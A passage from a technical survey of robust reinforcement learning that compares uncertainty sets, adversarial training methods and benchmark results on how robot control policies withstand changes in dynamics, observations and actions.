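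Their method, LUCID, takes the worst case over alternative predictions that lie within a KL radius of the model's own and give very little probability to latent states unlike those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy add the second condition because a learned model can assign high probability to a state that no physical system could reach, and an adversary would exploit such errors. They use held-out trajectories to set both limits. They then train a network to find the worst permitted change to each prediction, while training the robot's safety policy to withstand it.

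The first test of LUCID used a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. A safety filter built on the model's ordinary predictions let the car fail in 11.4% of trials. Taking the worst of ten sampled predictions reduced this to 6.1%, and LUCID reduced it to 3.8%. On a physical robot arm, LUCID's filter lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

The training data for the car already contained random steering reversals, so LUCID protects against hidden variation that was present during data collection. More data would describe this variation better but not remove it. The second condition keeps the robot from being too cautious about hallucinated states, but it would also tend to exclude a new kind of failure unlike anything in the data.

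### Ignorance and later change

The case for learned sets depends on what the designer is worried about. Let $p_0$ be the distribution that produced the data after some state and action, $\hat p$ the estimate from those data, and $p_1$ the distribution in deployment. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\hat p-p_1\|_1\;\le\;\|\hat p-p_0\|_1+\|p_0-p_1\|_1$$

The first term on the right reflects uncertainty about the environment that produced the data. It shrinks as relevant data accumulate, and $\psi$ bounds it with high probability. The second term reflects any later change in that environment, and samples from $p_0$ alone give no information about its size.

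To cover both terms, the designer needs a radius of $\psi+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest change to guard against. The designer can't get $\Delta$ from the data, yet it makes up more of the radius as the amount of data grows. In the example with 10 states and $\Delta=0.2$, increasing the number of samples per state and action from 100 to 10,000 reduces the total radius from 0.71 to 0.25 and raises the share that comes from $\Delta$ from 28% to 80%.

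| Method | Effect of more data on the set | Allowance for a later change |
|---|---|---|
| Petrik and Russell: credible regions and RSVF | Shrinks towards a point | None |
| Chenreddy and Delage: sets of action values | Shrinks for actions that the data include | None |
| Derman and colleagues: online posterior sets | Centre moves, radius stays the same | A fixed radius, and updates after the change |
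| Foffano and colleagues: steered trajectories | Generator improves, $\alpha$ stays the same | Rare bad trajectories become more common |
| Herremans and colleagues: robust planning | Model improves, radius stays the same | A chosen radius, where the models agree |
| Seo and Bajcsy: latent disturbances | Settles at the variation in the data | Variation like that in the data |

In the third, fourth and fifth rows, the designer picks the number that sets the allowance, so the data determine only the centre of the set or the quality of the model. Better statistical methods can even reduce protection against change. A Hoeffding set that is much larger than sampling error requires may happen to include the dynamics of a slippery floor, and a method such as RSVF removes that excess.

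This objection does not apply when the environment is fixed and data are scarce, which is the setting Petrik and Russell address. Online learning can also handle some changes after they happen, provided the agent survives the first few failures.

Data from many environments or a long period can provide some information about future changes. A company with robots on a thousand floors could estimate how often a floor gives way within a year and use that estimate to choose $\Delta$. This assumes that next year's changes will resemble the recorded ones, and the estimate would still leave out any cause that has never affected one of the company's floors.

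## Do general sets cover the failures that occur?

A general set is defined without reference to any particular cause of failure, but some general sets exclude whole classes of failure, however large they are made. These exclusions matter because supporters hope general sets will contain failures from causes that have never occurred. Such causes are missing from recorded data, and engineers may not think of them.

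### Which failures each set contains

In the robot example, "forward" normally leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. With a weak motor, the robot lands on A or B with probability 0.5 each. With a rotten floor, it drops to C with probability 0.1 and otherwise lands as before. The table gives the smallest size at which each set contains each of these two faults.

| Set | Weak motor | Rotten floor |
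|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Contamination | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Transport | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| KL | 0.51 | Never |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | Never |
| Probabilistic action perturbation | 0.44 | Never |

The two faults do about the same harm, since "forward" is worth 9 with the weak motor and 8.82 with the rotten floor. Yet of the two, a total variation set of size 0.2 contains only the rotten floor, and a transport set of size 0.5 contains only the weak motor. The other three sets in the lower half of the table never contain the rotten floor. A designer who picks a distance therefore also ranks the possible failures, even if unintentionally.

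Published guarantees can also sound broader than they are. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on recorded data from a robot and an imperfect simulator, and aims to keep the policy working as the robot's parts wear out. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the policy's return as long as the dynamics change by less than a threshold in Wasserstein distance. But the proof treats a limit on the *average* distance that probability moves as if it were a limit on how far *each* next state moves.

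Rare, long jumps satisfy the first limit but break the second. The bound is valid for a joint that always turns slightly less than it should, but not for a floor that occasionally gives way. Queeney and colleagues' perturbation functions also miss rare, long jumps.

Knowing whether the set includes a failure isn't enough to predict whether the policy will handle it. A policy can still work under changes outside its set, as Tessler and colleagues found with body masses not used in training. Because deep-learning methods only approximate the worst case, a policy can also fail under changes that the set includes.

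### Why one adversary may not cover its own set

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue that a single action adversary represents few of the environments a designer cares about. One reason is that it acts only through the robot's motors, so it can't reproduce every change in mass or friction. The other is that a deterministic adversary always pushes the same way in the same state, so the agent learns that the opposite push never comes, even though the uncertainty set includes it.

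Their example is a robot that walks east in a crosswind. Suppose the wind $w$ is 1 from the south or −1 from the north and lasts for the whole episode. The robot chooses a lean $x$ and receives a reward of $-(x+w)^2$. If the adversary always sends a south wind, the robot learns a lean of −1, which earns 0 in that wind, −4 in a north wind and −1 in calm weather. If half the training episodes have a south wind and half have a north wind, the best lean is 0, which earns −1 in either wind and 0 in calm weather.

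Adding random noise to a single adversary's pushes doesn't solve the problem. With a little noise, the robot can still lean against the average push. With a lot of noise, the pushes vary from step to step and largely cancel out, so the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries, usually three or five, each starting from different random network weights. In each episode, one randomly chosen adversary changes the agent's motor commands, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from its own. If the agent gets used to one adversary, another can lower its return by pushing in a different direction. However, nothing forces the adversaries to differ, and because the agent maximises its average return against them, it can still perform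 poorly against one.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether agents were robust across the uncertainty set they were trained on by swapping adversaries between training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, although every adversary obeyed the same limits. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against all of them. A high return against the training adversary is therefore poor evidence of robustness, even to perturbations of the same kind.

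### Populations against domain randomisation

The next experiments used changes that action perturbations probably can't reproduce. The first group of tests changed the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of its whole body. The second group gave some parts the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest. Domain randomisation used the first group's mass and friction ranges for training. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

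| Task and test | Ordinary PPO | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
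| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, uneven friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary made little difference in the mass and friction tests, unlike in Tessler and colleagues' experiments. Populations of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and very little on Ant. Larger populations weren't always better, and on Hopper results roughly declined beyond three adversaries. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population got less training.

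On Hopper with uneven friction, populations and domain randomisation had similar average scores, but their scores differed in the eight individual tests. In five of them, the populations scored between 2,080 and 2,240 and domain randomisation between 1,560 and 1,650. In the other three, the populations scored about 600, barely above the roughly 550 from ordinary training, while domain randomisation scored almost 1,700.

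The robot's foot had the higher friction in two of those three tests. The same would be true of the third if the labels of the last two tests, which are listed out of order, were swapped in the published results. If so, training with perturbed actions doesn't prepare Hopper for a foot with too much grip. Domain randomisation prepared it reasonably well because someone had included friction among the parameters to vary.

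Domain randomisation failed in a different way on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner simulated in two dimensions. In training, friction was multiplied by 0.1 to 0.9. The resulting policy did well at the lowest friction and badly elsewhere, and its average score over the training conditions was 32% lower than ordinary PPO's. Domain randomisation is meant to maximise that average, so it must have failed to optimise its own objective. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead, it was the most robust method, but the adversarial methods did not need a friction range to be chosen.

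That is an advantage, but these experiments don't show what a designer could achieve without any knowledge of the disturbances. Although the adversaries never changed mass or friction, Vinitsky and colleagues chose the training settings by how well policies did in tests that varied both.

### An earlier benchmark with named parameters

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared five algorithms, all versions of TD3, on tasks where a simulated robot has to run, hop, walk or stand up. Three physical parameters varied in each task, either three masses or two masses and friction. The researchers trained ten policies with each algorithm, for five million steps each, and tested every policy on a grid of parameter values. They rescaled the scores so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues' method of searching for the worst parameters, gets 1.

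| Method | What it trains against | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | Worst values of the tested parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomisation | Random values of the tested parameters | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | Forces on chosen body parts | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy action perturbation | Wrong actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Action perturbation, the only general method in the comparison, had a lower worst-case score than ordinary training in all five tasks. Most of the deficit comes from the task where a humanoid has to stand up, and scores on that task varied enormously between runs. Without it, the method's average worst-case score is about −0.18. The results show that action perturbation did not protect against these changes, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

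RARL, whose designers chose where the adversary applies forces, improved worst-case performance in every task. Training against these forces protected it against changes in mass and friction, as in Pinto and colleagues' experiments, but its average performance was considerably lower than TD3's in three tasks.

The tests favoured M2TD3 and domain randomisation because both had trained on the parameters that the tests varied. The ranges were also so wide that slightly wrong motor commands could not imitate some of the changes, such as raising HalfCheetah's friction to ten times its default. The comparison shows the value of having a correct list of parameters, but it gives little evidence of what happens when the list is wrong.

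Zouitine and colleagues say that methods that learn only from nominal samples perform worse because they can't learn from transitions in other environments. They left these methods out of their benchmark, so it doesn't test this claim. As a counterexample, in the EWoK experiments on CartPole, a KL method trained in one noisy environment did better than domain randomisation over the tested property.

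### A broader benchmark

The broadest comparison so far is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20 algorithms, 6 ordinary and 14 robust, and 220 altered environments. Half of the environments are for online algorithms, which practise in a simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset. The tasks include walking, manipulating objects, navigating mazes and driving. The researchers trained each algorithm five times, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes in every condition.

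Most of the changes were physical, such as different gravity, body proportions, motor strength, friction or wind. Some maze tests also opposed or rotated the agent's actions. Chen and colleagues sorted the changes into four levels. For the walking robots, the mildest level changed a quantity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. On their scale, a score of 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a good reference policy.

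Both robust and ordinary methods did worse as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 points at the most severe.

Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. For example, the three offline methods that generate future trajectories scored 9.8 points above the average of all ordinary algorithms. But all three build on the same strong offline algorithm, and they beat it by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9).

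The comparison with each method's own base algorithm also bears on the dispute between general and task-specific methods. Online methods that keep the nominal physics during training gained 5.5 points, and those that change the physics, by pushing the robot or randomising its parameters, gained 6.6. The intervals overlap widely, so knowledge of physical factors seems to have made little difference. But extra training could explain some of the gain for two of the three methods in the first group, which trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm.

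The 14 robust methods include few of the general sets that theorists study. Only one, RFQI, optimizes for the worst case over a set defined by a statistical distance. It learns from a fixed dataset and uses total variation with a radius of 0.3 or 0.5, so its adversary may move up to half of the probability. Chen and colleagues report its scores only in graphs and leave it out of the comparison with base algorithms because none matches it. They also used the best policy from each RFQI training run, but the last policy for most other methods. The benchmark therefore can't isolate how much the total variation set contributed.

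None of the algorithms was designed to withstand wrong actions. RARL comes closest in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, because its adversary there alters the arm's commands instead of pushing its body. Chen and colleagues test policies on action shifts, citing Tessler and colleagues' work in their definition, but they don't include that work's methods. The earlier work is still the main evidence about how well action robustness transfers to changes in mass and friction, and its results range from clear gains to none.

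### Observation adversaries and unexpected transfer

Several of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested perturb what the agent sees. In ATLA, a method by Huan Zhang and colleagues, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false one before the agent acts:

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\quad \tilde s_t=\nu(s_t),\quad \|\tilde s_t-s_t\|\le\epsilon$$

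The adversary changes only what the agent observes, not the robot's physical state. If a joint is at 10 degrees, the agent may see 11 and act on that, but the joint is still at 10 when the motors move it. As in RARL, the agent and the adversary take turns training. A designer needs only the limit $\epsilon$, so this is another general perturbation family.

A refined version, ATLA-SA, penalises the policy if its action at a state differs much from its action at the worst nearby state. It also gives the agent a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it detect a persistent error.

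Chen and colleagues then tested one kind of disturbance at a time on Hopper, using the same 22 settings for online and offline methods. Among the online methods, ATLA-SA did best against disturbed observations, which it was designed to handle, and also against disturbed actions. Domain randomisation with SAC did best against changed dynamics. It also did best when actions took effect late, although its training had varied gravity, body proportions and motor strength but not timing.

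There is a plausible reason why practice with false observations helps with wrong actions. Suppose that a deterministic policy changes its action by at most $\lambda$ for each unit of change in the observation. Then

$$\|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|\;\le\;\lambda\epsilon$$

A false observation has the same effect on the environment as a small change of action. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, $\epsilon$ is 0.075 on Hopper, so with $\lambda=2$ the adversary could shift an action by up to 0.15, about as much as in many of the action tests. But the same training encourages a smaller $\lambda$, and a smoother policy is exposed to smaller action errors during training.

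ATLA-SA's longer training and its memory could also explain its result. It trained for 5 million steps, compared with 1 million for domain randomisation. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), memory limits the effect of a single bad observation and can help an agent detect changed dynamics. The benchmark doesn't include ordinary PPO with the same memory and training time, so it's unclear how much the adversary contributed.

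Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target doesn't reliably predict where the method will do best. They add that the ranking also depends on the task and on exactly how a test disturbs the robot. Supporters of general sets can point out that protection spread to disturbances that neither method had trained for, but critics can reply that nobody predicted where it would spread, so a designer can't rely on it before deployment.

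Schott and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that noisy exploration and maximum entropy learning suit smooth uncertainties but usually not specific attacks. Eysenbach and Levine's obstacle test is a partial exception, since a new obstacle is an abrupt change and the maximum entropy policy often got past it. But the obstacle stayed in place, and an attacker would have moved it to block the routes the policy used most.

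### Several disturbances at once

Robots usually face several disturbances at once. A worn motor may be weak and slow, and its sensors may be noisy. A policy that is robust to one of these problems may not be robust to the others.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, derive a bound for a robot with both observation errors and action noise. They study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Up to a constant, the shortfall from an expert's return over $H$ steps is at most

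$$H L_r L_f^{H}\Big(\epsilon_0+\sum_i\delta_i+\lambda\epsilon_s+\sigma\sqrt d\Big)$$

Here $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how strongly rewards and next states respond to small changes. The first term in the brackets, $\epsilon_0$, is the policy's initial distance from the expert, and $\delta_i$ is how much the $i$-th training update changes the policy. The product $\lambda\epsilon_s$ is the policy's sensitivity times the size of the observation error, as in the argument about ATLA. The last term comes from random noise of size $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ components of the action.

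A perfectly smooth policy would have $\lambda=0$, but the other terms would remain. With seven motors and $\sigma=0.1$, the noise term alone is about 0.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training has to control both sources of error, and propose one penalty on $\lambda$ and another on $\delta_i$. The second penalty keeps training stable, but it doesn't reduce the action noise term.

The bound can't be used to predict how bad the combined effect will be. If $L_f$ is 1.05, the factor $L_f^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps, so the bound may be far above any loss that occurs.

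Chen and colleagues measured how combined disturbances affected ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods in their tests. RORL smooths its policy and value estimates around the recorded states, so, like ATLA-SA, it mainly targets observation errors. One set of tests gave Hopper altered friction, masses and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and actions that took effect one or two steps late. The researchers took the ranges from an earlier humanoid robot project. The other set disturbed an arm that pushes an object to a goal.

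In both sets, combining the disturbances lowered scores more than any single disturbance did, and both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Changed dynamics were the most damaging single disturbance. The second most damaging differed between tasks. Delays lowered Hopper's score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall, while moving the goal lowered the arm's score by about a quarter.

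Some of these tests may be too hard for any policy. The arm's link masses, for example, could range from 0.03 to 32 times normal. The Hopper ranges are more moderate, with link masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal, so the Hopper results are better evidence that protection against one kind of error doesn't extend to realistic combinations of errors.

### Delays, cameras and safety limits

A general set can also cover only part of a failure, as with delays. When an action takes effect one step late, the robot executes its previous command instead of its current one, which perturbs the action by the difference between the two. Training with shifts of up to 0.2, as in most of Nie and colleagues' tasks, covers the delay as long as commands change by no more than 0.2 per step. A robot exceeds this limit when it has to reverse its motors quickly to stay upright, which is also when a delay is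 most dangerous.

A change in the robot's joints may be harder to cover. Qiao and colleagues trained a non-robust algorithm on recordings from a normal Hopper and from one with a restricted range of joint rotation. Despite this training, the policy lost 41% of its return at the medium level and 72% at the hardest when they changed the joints during testing. It did even worse when trained with only a tenth of the normal Hopper's data. These tests show that the failure is serious, but not which uncertainty set would prevent it.

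Robots that use cameras have further ways to fail. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it under eight kinds of disturbance. At the strongest level, the policy kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under altered gravity but only 33% when the images were blurry. An uncertainty set of transition kernels for the arms' joints wouldn't include blur, because blur changes the images the policy receives, not how the arms move.

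A set defined by distance between images could contain blur, but that distance might be a poor guide to harm. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13%, while altered brightness changed them about seven times as much and did almost no harm. If a designer sets the radius by how much the image changes, the set could mostly cover harmless differences in lighting. Floor distance had the same problem in the robot example, where a collapse directly underfoot counted as far away.

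These results come from one model without robust training, and the score measures how closely the joints follow a recorded demonstration, which may not reflect how often the battery goes in. The results still point to a gap in the evidence, because most tests of robust reinforcement learning give the agent its exact physical state instead of camera images.

A designer can also choose a suitable uncertainty set but leave the failure out of the training objective. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, then tested it with friction, mass, damping and timing beyond the training ranges. The policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the allowed joint strain in all of them. SPiDR, a safe-learning method that also trains with randomised physics, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the allowed strain in 84% of episodes.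 We can infer little about the two uncertainty sets from this difference, because only SPiDR was trained to limit the strain.

### What would settle the dispute

All three benchmarks are lists of disturbances, mainly changes to mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. Engineers include the same factors in domain randomisation. General sets should be most useful for failures missing from such lists, so the benchmarks are badly suited to showing their main advantage. Queeney and colleagues came closer to testing it when they randomised one parameter in training and changed another in testing, and the results clearly favoured their general set.

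In a better test, one group would collect the failures and hide them from everyone who designs or tunes a method until all the policies were final. Ideally the failures would come from the repair records of working robots, because the dispute is about failures that occur, and the designers of a benchmark can include any failure they imagine, as often as they like. Engineers would also write their task-specific lists without seeing the failures, so the test would measure how often such lists miss one.

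Every method would use the same base algorithm, amount of training and memory. The comparison should also include random perturbations of equal size and ordinary learning with a lower discount factor. Without those controls, a gain might come from noise or a shorter horizon rather than from optimizing for the worst case.

Designers would have to tune their methods in the nominal environment alone. Nominal return is usually highest when the uncertainty set is smallest, so tuning for it would remove most of the protection. One solution is to let every method give up the same share of nominal return, say 5%, and use the largest set that stays within that limit. The same rule could determine the width of the ranges in domain randomisation.

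The results should appear separately for each kind of failure, because Hopper's average obscured three tests in which the populations gave almost no protection. If general sets clearly beat the controls and the engineers' lists on most of the hidden failures, that would be good evidence of broad coverage. If they helped only with failures that resemble the perturbations used in training, a general set would just be another list of disturbances in mathematical form.

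## Do general sets include too many impossible environments?

Critics also object that general sets include impossible environments. Some sets let the agent jump to states it could never reach, and others let the adversary combine conditions that never occur together. If no real environment could produce the worst case in a set, the policy gives up return without gaining any protection, and it may do worse in the environments that can occur.

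### Jumps to distant states

*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) gives the example of a drone in a gust of wind. The gust may push the drone in any direction, but it ends up somewhere nearby. A contamination set lets the drone end up anywhere, so the penalty is almost the same at every step, whether or not a hazard is nearby.

Their remedy keeps the mixture $(1-R)p+Rq$ but allows $q$ to put probability only on neighbours of the current state. A neighbour of $s$ is any state that at least one action can reach from $s$ in a single step of the nominal environment. Write $\mathcal N(s)$ for the neighbours of $s$. Hwang and Hong minimise costs, but in terms of rewards their learning target is

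$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-R)\,V(s')+R\min_{x\in\mathcal N(s)}V(x)\Big]$$

Wang and Zou's target instead takes the minimum over all states. In the robot example, A and B are neighbours of the starting position, but the collapsed floor at C isn't. With $R=0.1$, restricting the minimum to neighbours therefore gives "forward" a value of 9.62, the same as action perturbations at $\alpha=0.1$, compared with 8.82 under contamination.

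For small problems, their algorithm records every next state it has seen from each state and takes the minimum over that list. It needs about as many samples as ordinary Q-learning if the list includes the worst neighbour.

Such lists take too much memory in large problems, so Hwang and Hong add a second, "pessimistic" agent that learns to earn as little reward as possible. At every step, it takes its own action from the main agent's current state and lands in a state $x'$. The main agent then uses $V(x')$ in place of the minimum. This state is always a neighbour, because the training environment produced it. However, the simulator has to try two actions from the same state, and training took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm, DDPG.

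The pessimistic agent can also pick the wrong neighbour, because it prefers states where it could do great harm if it stayed in control, and the main agent might recover from those states easily. In CliffWalking, at least, the pessimistic agent's choices almost always matched the minimum over the list.

Hwang and Hong tested the method on CliffWalking and a non-slippery version of FrozenLake, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. On CliffWalking, both new algorithms learned to keep away from the cliff, while ordinary Q-learning learned a path along its edge. Contamination-based Q-learning didn't learn the safer route either, as expected from its uniform penalty. Both new algorithms also performed better under random actions in the two tasks.

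The test suits the new set very well, though. Moves in these grids are deterministic, so some action leads to each neighbour, and the worst transitions are the same as in Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic version with $\alpha=R$. The set therefore includes random replacement of up to a fraction $R$ of the actions.

On larger tasks, with random actions or changed physical parameters, the method beat the alternatives only in some cases. In simulated walking tasks, an untrained pessimistic agent that picked neighbours at random did about as well as the trained one. Learning from random neighbours is close to ordinary training with some random actions, so the gain in those tasks may have little to do with training for the worst case.

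### Is "neighbouring" domain knowledge?

The algorithm learns from samples which states are neighbours, so nobody has to specify them. But the rule assumes that transitions impossible in training will stay impossible in deployment. Hwang and Hong defend this assumption by arguing that designers make the training environment as realistic as they can.

The assumption fails even for some gusts in their own example. A drone's neighbours are the states it can reach with its own rotors, so a gust that overpowers the rotors could push the drone to a state outside the set. The rule also excludes the collapsed floor, as Kumar and colleagues' similar restriction did. The rule removes many impossible jumps, but it also removes every failure that the simulator can't produce.

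The simulator's design also affects which states are neighbours. If a drone chooses an action 100 times a second, each state's neighbours are much closer to it than if the drone chooses once a second. Hwang and Hong point out that if the simulator's noise gives every state a small probability of coming next, every state is a neighbour and the set becomes the contamination set again.

Defining "neighbouring" therefore requires some domain knowledge, but this knowledge is about how the system normally moves. The person who builds the simulator can supply it without having to predict what will go wrong.

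### Conditions that never occur together

Removing impossible jumps doesn't stop the adversary from choosing incompatible conditions in different states. Suppose a drone has to fly through two gates in sequence, in a steady wind from the left or the right. Either wind helps at one gate, where the drone then gets through with probability 0.9, and hinders at the other, where the probability is 0.5. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone gets through both gates with probability

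$$0.9\times0.5=0.45$$

A rectangular set allows the worst wind at each gate separately, which gives

$$0.5\times0.5=0.25$$

Every transition in this second calculation is possible on its own, but no steady wind produces both.

The difference can change which route a planner chooses. Suppose a detour succeeds with probability 0.4 in any wind. A planner that uses the rectangular set takes the detour, because its worst case for the gates is 0.25. But the route through the gates succeeds with probability at least 0.45 in both possible environments, so the detour is less safe in either one. The ratio between the true and rectangular worst cases also grows as the course gets longer. With ten gates, five of each kind, the true worst case is about 1.8% and the rectangular one about 0.1%.

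Defenders of rectangular sets reply that nobody has an efficient general method without some similar structure. Without it, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, as a proof in Grand-Clément's notes shows. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) strengthen this reply in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. They prove that finding a good policy is NP-hard even when the set is a finite list of complete environments, such as one kernel for each wind. Evaluating a policy is easy for such a set, because a program can calculate the policy's return in every environment and take the lowest.

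An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total cost is between 0 and 100. Even finding a policy whose worst-case cost is within 48 of the best possible is NP-hard.

Kitamura and colleagues also disprove earlier claims, including some from Kitamura's work, that a version of gradient descent always finds a nearly optimal policy. Their counterexample has only three states, two actions and two kernels. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to the policy raises that cost, although another policy's is only 0.1. Gradient descent can get stuck when two kernels are equally bad for the current policy but reducing the cost under each requires opposite changes.

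These results apply to the hardest problems of each kind. With two winds and a few routes, a designer can compare all the routes. The hardness results explain why a general algorithm with guarantees needs some structure, but they don't show that a particular task needs full independence between states.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, relax this independence and keep an efficient algorithm. They write every next-state distribution as a mixture of $r$ shared distributions, which they call factors:

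$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are fixed, nonnegative and sum to 1. The adversary picks each factor $w_i$ from its own set, independently of the other factors. If two states have the same weights, the adversary has to give them the same next-state distribution. If every state-action pair has its own factor, the set is an ordinary $(s,a)$-rectangular one.

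In each round of value iteration, the algorithm finds each factor's lowest possible expected value, then combines these values using the weights. This works because the weights are never negative, so lowering a factor's expected value cannot raise the value of any state or action that uses it. The adversary therefore never has to help the agent in one state to hurt it in another.

For the same reason, independent factors can't represent the wind, which helps at one gate and hinders at the other. They are better suited to causes that do harm everywhere. Goyal and Grand-Clement give the example of a patient's genetics, which may affect how a disease progresses at every stage.

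They tested the method on maintaining a machine that wears out and on choosing a patient's drug dose. A numerical procedure found the factors by approximately factorising the nominal kernel, using 12 factors for the machine's 20 state-action pairs and 8 for the patient's 15 state-action pairs before death. This requires no engineering or medical knowledge, but the factors may not correspond to real common causes.

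The table compares factor-based sets with s-rectangular sets. The adversary can change any probability in a factor or a kernel by at most 0.09. Returns are scaled so that the ordinary policy's return in the nominal environment is 100, and each worst case is the lowest return over the set named in its row.

| Problem and set | Robust policy, nominal environment | Robust policy, worst case | Ordinary policy, worst case |
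|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor-based | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 97.8 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| Patient, factor-based | 92.9 | 36.6 | 35.6 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 89.6 | 38.7 | 31.5 |

For the machine, the factor-based method produced the ordinary policy, so it gave up no return but gained nothing in the worst case. For the patient, it gave up less return than the s-rectangular method but also gained much less in the worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clement then drew 10,000 random kernels near the nominal one, letting every probability vary separately. The factor-based policies earned more on average, 97.6 against 95.8 for the machine and 73.8 against 64.9 for the patient. But averaging over random kernels favours policies close to the ordinary one, so these results don't show which policy is safer.

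### Parameters that drift slowly

Another approach is to use named physical parameters and limit how fast they can change. In the gate example, let the wind be a number $w$ from −1 to 1, with pass probabilities of $0.7+0.2w$ at the first gate and $0.7-0.2w$ at the second. If the wind can change by at most $L$ between the gates, the worst case is

$$0.5\times(0.9-0.2L)=0.45-0.1L$$

A steady wind has $L=0$ and gives 0.45, while a wind that can reverse completely has $L=2$ and gives the rectangular value of 0.25.

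Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, build this limit into training. Their adversary changes the simulator's parameters $\psi$ a little at a time:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$$

A pendulum's rod may slowly lose mass, for example, but it can't be heavy at one step and light at the next. The worst case now depends on the current parameters $\psi$ as well as the state, so an exact solution has to include $\psi$ in the state. Value iteration then converges as usual, but only if the agent can observe $\psi$.

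Zouitine and colleagues compare three versions of the policy. The Oracle version receives the true parameters, which a robot in deployment may have no way to measure. The Stacked version also receives the previous state and action, from which it may infer something about the parameters. The plain version receives only the current state, so there may be no optimal policy that stays the same over time. All three need a simulator with adjustable parameters during training.

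The researchers added the limit to M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues' worst-parameter method, and tested it on five simulated robots with three uncertain parameters each. They scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set $L=0.001$, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. The table gives average scores across the five tasks, on a scale where ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

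| Method | What the policy sees | Worst slow drift | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | State | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with parameters visible | State and parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Domain randomisation | State | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Time-constrained, plain | State | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Time-constrained, Stacked | State, previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
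| Time-constrained, Oracle | State and parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The plain version is the best evidence that some robust policies are more cautious than they need to be. Its worst case over fixed parameters was about the same as M2TD3's, but its average improvement over TD3 was almost three times as large as M2TD3's. It had a better average than M2TD3 in all five tasks and a better worst case in four, but on the four-legged Ant its worst case was no better than ordinary TD3's. Results also varied widely between training runs, especially for the humanoid.

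It's less clear that ruling out sudden changes caused the improvement. Zouitine and colleagues say that the leading methods let the parameters change freely at every step, but Tanabe and colleagues designed M2TD3's objective for parameters that stay fixed during an episode. The slow adversary may instead have made training easier. The Oracle results also point to training difficulties. A policy can always ignore the parameters it sees, so the best Oracle policy must do at least as well as the best plain one in the worst case over fixed parameters. Yet the Oracle version scored 0.39, while the plain version scored 1.02.

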